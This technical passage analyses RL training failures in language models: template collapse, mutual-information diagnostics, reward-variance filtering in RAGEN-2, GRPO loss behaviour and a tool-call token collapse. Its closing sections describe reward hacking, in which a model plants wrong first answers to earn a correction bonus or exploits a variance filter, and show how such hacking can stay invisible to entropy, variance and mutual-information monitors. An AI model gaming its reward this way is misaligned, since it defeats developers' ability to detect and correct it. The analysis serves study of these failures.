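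A continuous version compares a trace's probability after its own question with its average probability over all P questions:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p(Z \mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z \mid X_j)\right].$$

Here |Z| is the number of tokens in the trace, and the final estimate averages this over all traces. It is zero if the trace is equally likely under every question. The part in brackets can't exceed log P, or 3 bits with eight questions, because the average includes the trace's own question. The measure can therefore detect when reasoning no longer depends on the question, but it soon reaches its ceiling when the dependence is strong.

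The test also can't establish that the model used the question. A trace that copies the numbers from a question and then follows a stock argument would be easy to match to that question. The method needs no second model, but scoring 128 traces against eight questions takes 1,024 calculations.

In runs trained without a remedy, the matching rate fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format wouldn't have helped, because some runs with low mutual information had almost perfect formatting.

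### How useful is a correlation of 0.39?

Across runs with different training settings, the mutual-information measure was a better guide to task success than entropy. Its rank correlation with success was as high as +0.39, while entropy's was between −0.11 and −0.14. Even 0.39 is modest: if mutual information and task success are roughly normally distributed, the run with more mutual information would be the more successful of a random pair about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

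The correlation may also overstate how well the measure would work within a single set-up. Some runs differed in how strictly they filtered prompts, and filtering raised both mutual information and success.

The level of the matching rate alone is a poor guide to whether the model is succeeding. In one comparison on Sokoban, the most successful run solved 45% of puzzles with a matching rate of 36%. Another run had a matching rate of 91% but solved 16% of puzzles and then collapsed. A sharp fall in the matching rate during a run is still a good reason to read some outputs.

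### Does regularisation take over when rewards stop varying?

Wang, Gui and colleagues explain template collapse by two forces in each update. The task gradient comes from differences in reward. The regularisation gradient comes from the KL penalty and from a bonus for entropy, neither of which depends on reward. When rewards barely differ, they argue, the task gradient becomes weak and regularisation takes over, which wears away the differences between the model's responses to different questions. Their bound on the task gradient for a question x is

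$$\|g_{\text{task}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}.$$

The proof assumes that the advantage is the reward minus its mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance term and leaves

$$\|g_{\text{GRPO}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}.$$

Under GRPO, low reward variance therefore guarantees a weak task gradient only when the variance is zero or small compared with the constant that some implementations add to the denominator. Low variance can still spoil GRPO's updates by magnifying random noise in the rewards, as an appendix to *RAGEN-2* describes, rather than by letting regularisation dominate.

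A second bound, on the signal-to-noise ratio, still holds after the division but proves less than the researchers suggest. It equals √G times the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of their random noise, where G is the number of trajectories per question. The rewards' total variance includes the noise, so the bound cannot fall below √G, which is 4 for 16 trajectories. A more useful bound would count only the variance caused by the model's choices. For a model that always picks Dragon, that variance is zero, even though its rewards vary a lot.

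The KL penalty is also an unlikely cause of template collapse, because it pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning normally does depend on the question. *RAGEN-2* proves that staying close to the reference model preserves mutual information. In one set of training curves, mutual information stayed stable in runs that added KL or entropy regularisation and fell in the baseline run.

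Some of the measurements support the explanation better. When the researchers grouped prompts by reward variance, the task gradient was larger in groups with more variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed flat. But they also report substantial task gradients at variances near zero, as would be expected if noise were being amplified.

They then trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. The models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of puzzles, in order from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This is good evidence that models learn more from prompts with varied rewards. It doesn't show that regularisation causes the difference, because prompts with nearly equal rewards also provide less information about which actions work.

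### Training on the prompts with varied rewards

As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps those at the top until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, only the first two stay in the update. The number of prompts kept can change at every step, whereas StarPO-S keeps a fixed share.

The table shows how much filtering changed the peak success rate of Qwen2.5-3B, in percentage points. MetaMathQA is a set of math questions, and Countdown is an arithmetic game. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. DAPO already drops groups with identical rewards, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

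| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +6.9 |
| DAPO | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

The paper gives GRPO's average gain as 3.7, but its four GRPO results average 2.4. Filtering helped least with Dr. GRPO, the variant to which the original bound applies most directly. It should have helped there if weak task gradients were the main problem. The larger gain with GRPO fits the amplified-noise explanation, but that explanation doesn't explain PPO's gain, and differences this small could be chance.

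The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because different tables in the paper show gains of between 8 and 20 points for apparently the same Sokoban set-up with PPO. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer trajectories entered the update.

Filtering works best when some prompts have much more reward variance than others. When all prompts vary about equally, it mostly discards useful data, and it lowered success by 5 points in one Frozen Lake run with GRPO. It also stopped helping when the game became so random that reward variance mainly reflected luck.

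Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that a capable model could exploit the filter by making its rewards vary more. A faulty reward could also cause trouble without the model exploiting the filter. Suppose a model gets every final answer right, and earns 1.5 for correcting a wrong first answer but 1 for keeping a right one. The filter drops a question if every attempt starts right, because the rewards have no variance, but can keep it if one attempt starts wrong. Once the model has mastered most questions, the filter could therefore concentrate training on those where the bonus favours a wrong first answer.

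### Why a loss near zero is not convergence

In GRPO, the part of the loss that depends on reward is zero at the first update after sampling, however badly the model performs, if each trajectory counts equally. This part is the average advantage with its sign reversed, and the advantages in each group add up to zero. A loss near zero therefore doesn't mean that the model has little left to learn, as it does in most machine learning. The gradient can still be nonzero, because each advantage multiplies the gradient from a different trajectory. For example, two successes with advantages of +1 and two failures with −1 give a loss of zero but still produce a useful update.

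A group with identical rewards has no task gradient at all, but this isn't convergence either. All the attempts might be right, all might be wrong, or all might use the same exploit. If a model solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts has identical right-or-wrong rewards with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts per group, 66% of groups will be all right or all wrong, whether the model succeeds 95% of the time or fails 95% of the time. Developers therefore need to count all-right and all-wrong groups separately. When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends checking the variance within groups, the answer-extraction code, and the format reward. A bug in the extraction code can make correct answers look like failures.

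*RAGEN-2* automatically stops training if reward variance stays below 10% of its early average for five consecutive steps, or if validation success stays below 1% for five consecutive checks. The variance rule saves computing time, but it would also stop a model that had mastered its training questions.

Groups whose attempts all receive the same reward can still contain useful examples. When the ordinary gradient has vanished, *EchoRL* (2026) trains again on a high-entropy section of a successful trajectory. This can help when the attempts succeeded, but if they all failed, there is no successful trajectory to reuse.

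### A collapse without an exploit

Hao and colleagues studied tool-use models that collapsed even though collapse earned no reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard. A trajectory earned a reward of 1 if its tool calls and the final state of the system were both right, and 0 otherwise. During training, the reward suddenly dropped and KL divergence showed sustained spikes.

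The model had begun to confuse control tokens, which mark where a tool call or a turn begins and ends. At first, stray markers appeared in ordinary replies. Later, most outputs were a marker opening a tool call followed immediately by one ending the turn. The average success rate fell from 3.5% before training to 0%.

Reward hacking doesn't explain the collapse. An appendix suggests that the model cut the interaction short to maximise reward or avoid penalties, but an empty call earns nothing and the reward includes no penalties. Sparse success may have contributed. At a success rate of 3.5%, about three-quarters of groups of eight would contain no success and give no task gradient. The KL penalty was also very weak, with a weight of 0.0001, so even a divergence of 10 would have added a penalty of only 0.001.

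The collapsed model kept much of its ability. On another benchmark with a different format for tool calls, it scored 24.8%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. On the same benchmark in the format used in training, it scored 0, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model.

Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on corrected calls and written analyses of mistakes raised success on the original tasks to 25.8% but lowered the score in the unfamiliar format to 12.0%, so the remedy made the model more dependent on one way of writing calls. The share of replies with stray markers may be a more useful early warning than KL divergence, because it rose before the output became empty and directly shows what is going wrong.

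### When a hack looks like healthy training

A model can learn to exploit its reward without any of these signs. Kumar and Arunachalam's slide-making agent still had varied rewards at step 300, when it had already stopped finishing presentations. Reward variance is also misleading in the two hypothetical runs that both ended with 65% of final answers right. With the bonus of 0.5 for corrections, and if all the questions are equally hard, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.51 in run A and 0.71 in run B. Run B therefore looks healthier by this measure, even though nearly all its first answers are wrong.

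Entropy can stay steady in run B because there are many ways to write a wrong answer. Mutual information can stay high because a planted mistake still has to fit the question. The gradient norm needn't spike if the habit spreads gradually. KL divergence would rise, but it also rises when a model improves. Going from 5% to 95% wrong first answers requires the same minimum divergence as going from 5% to 95% right ones.
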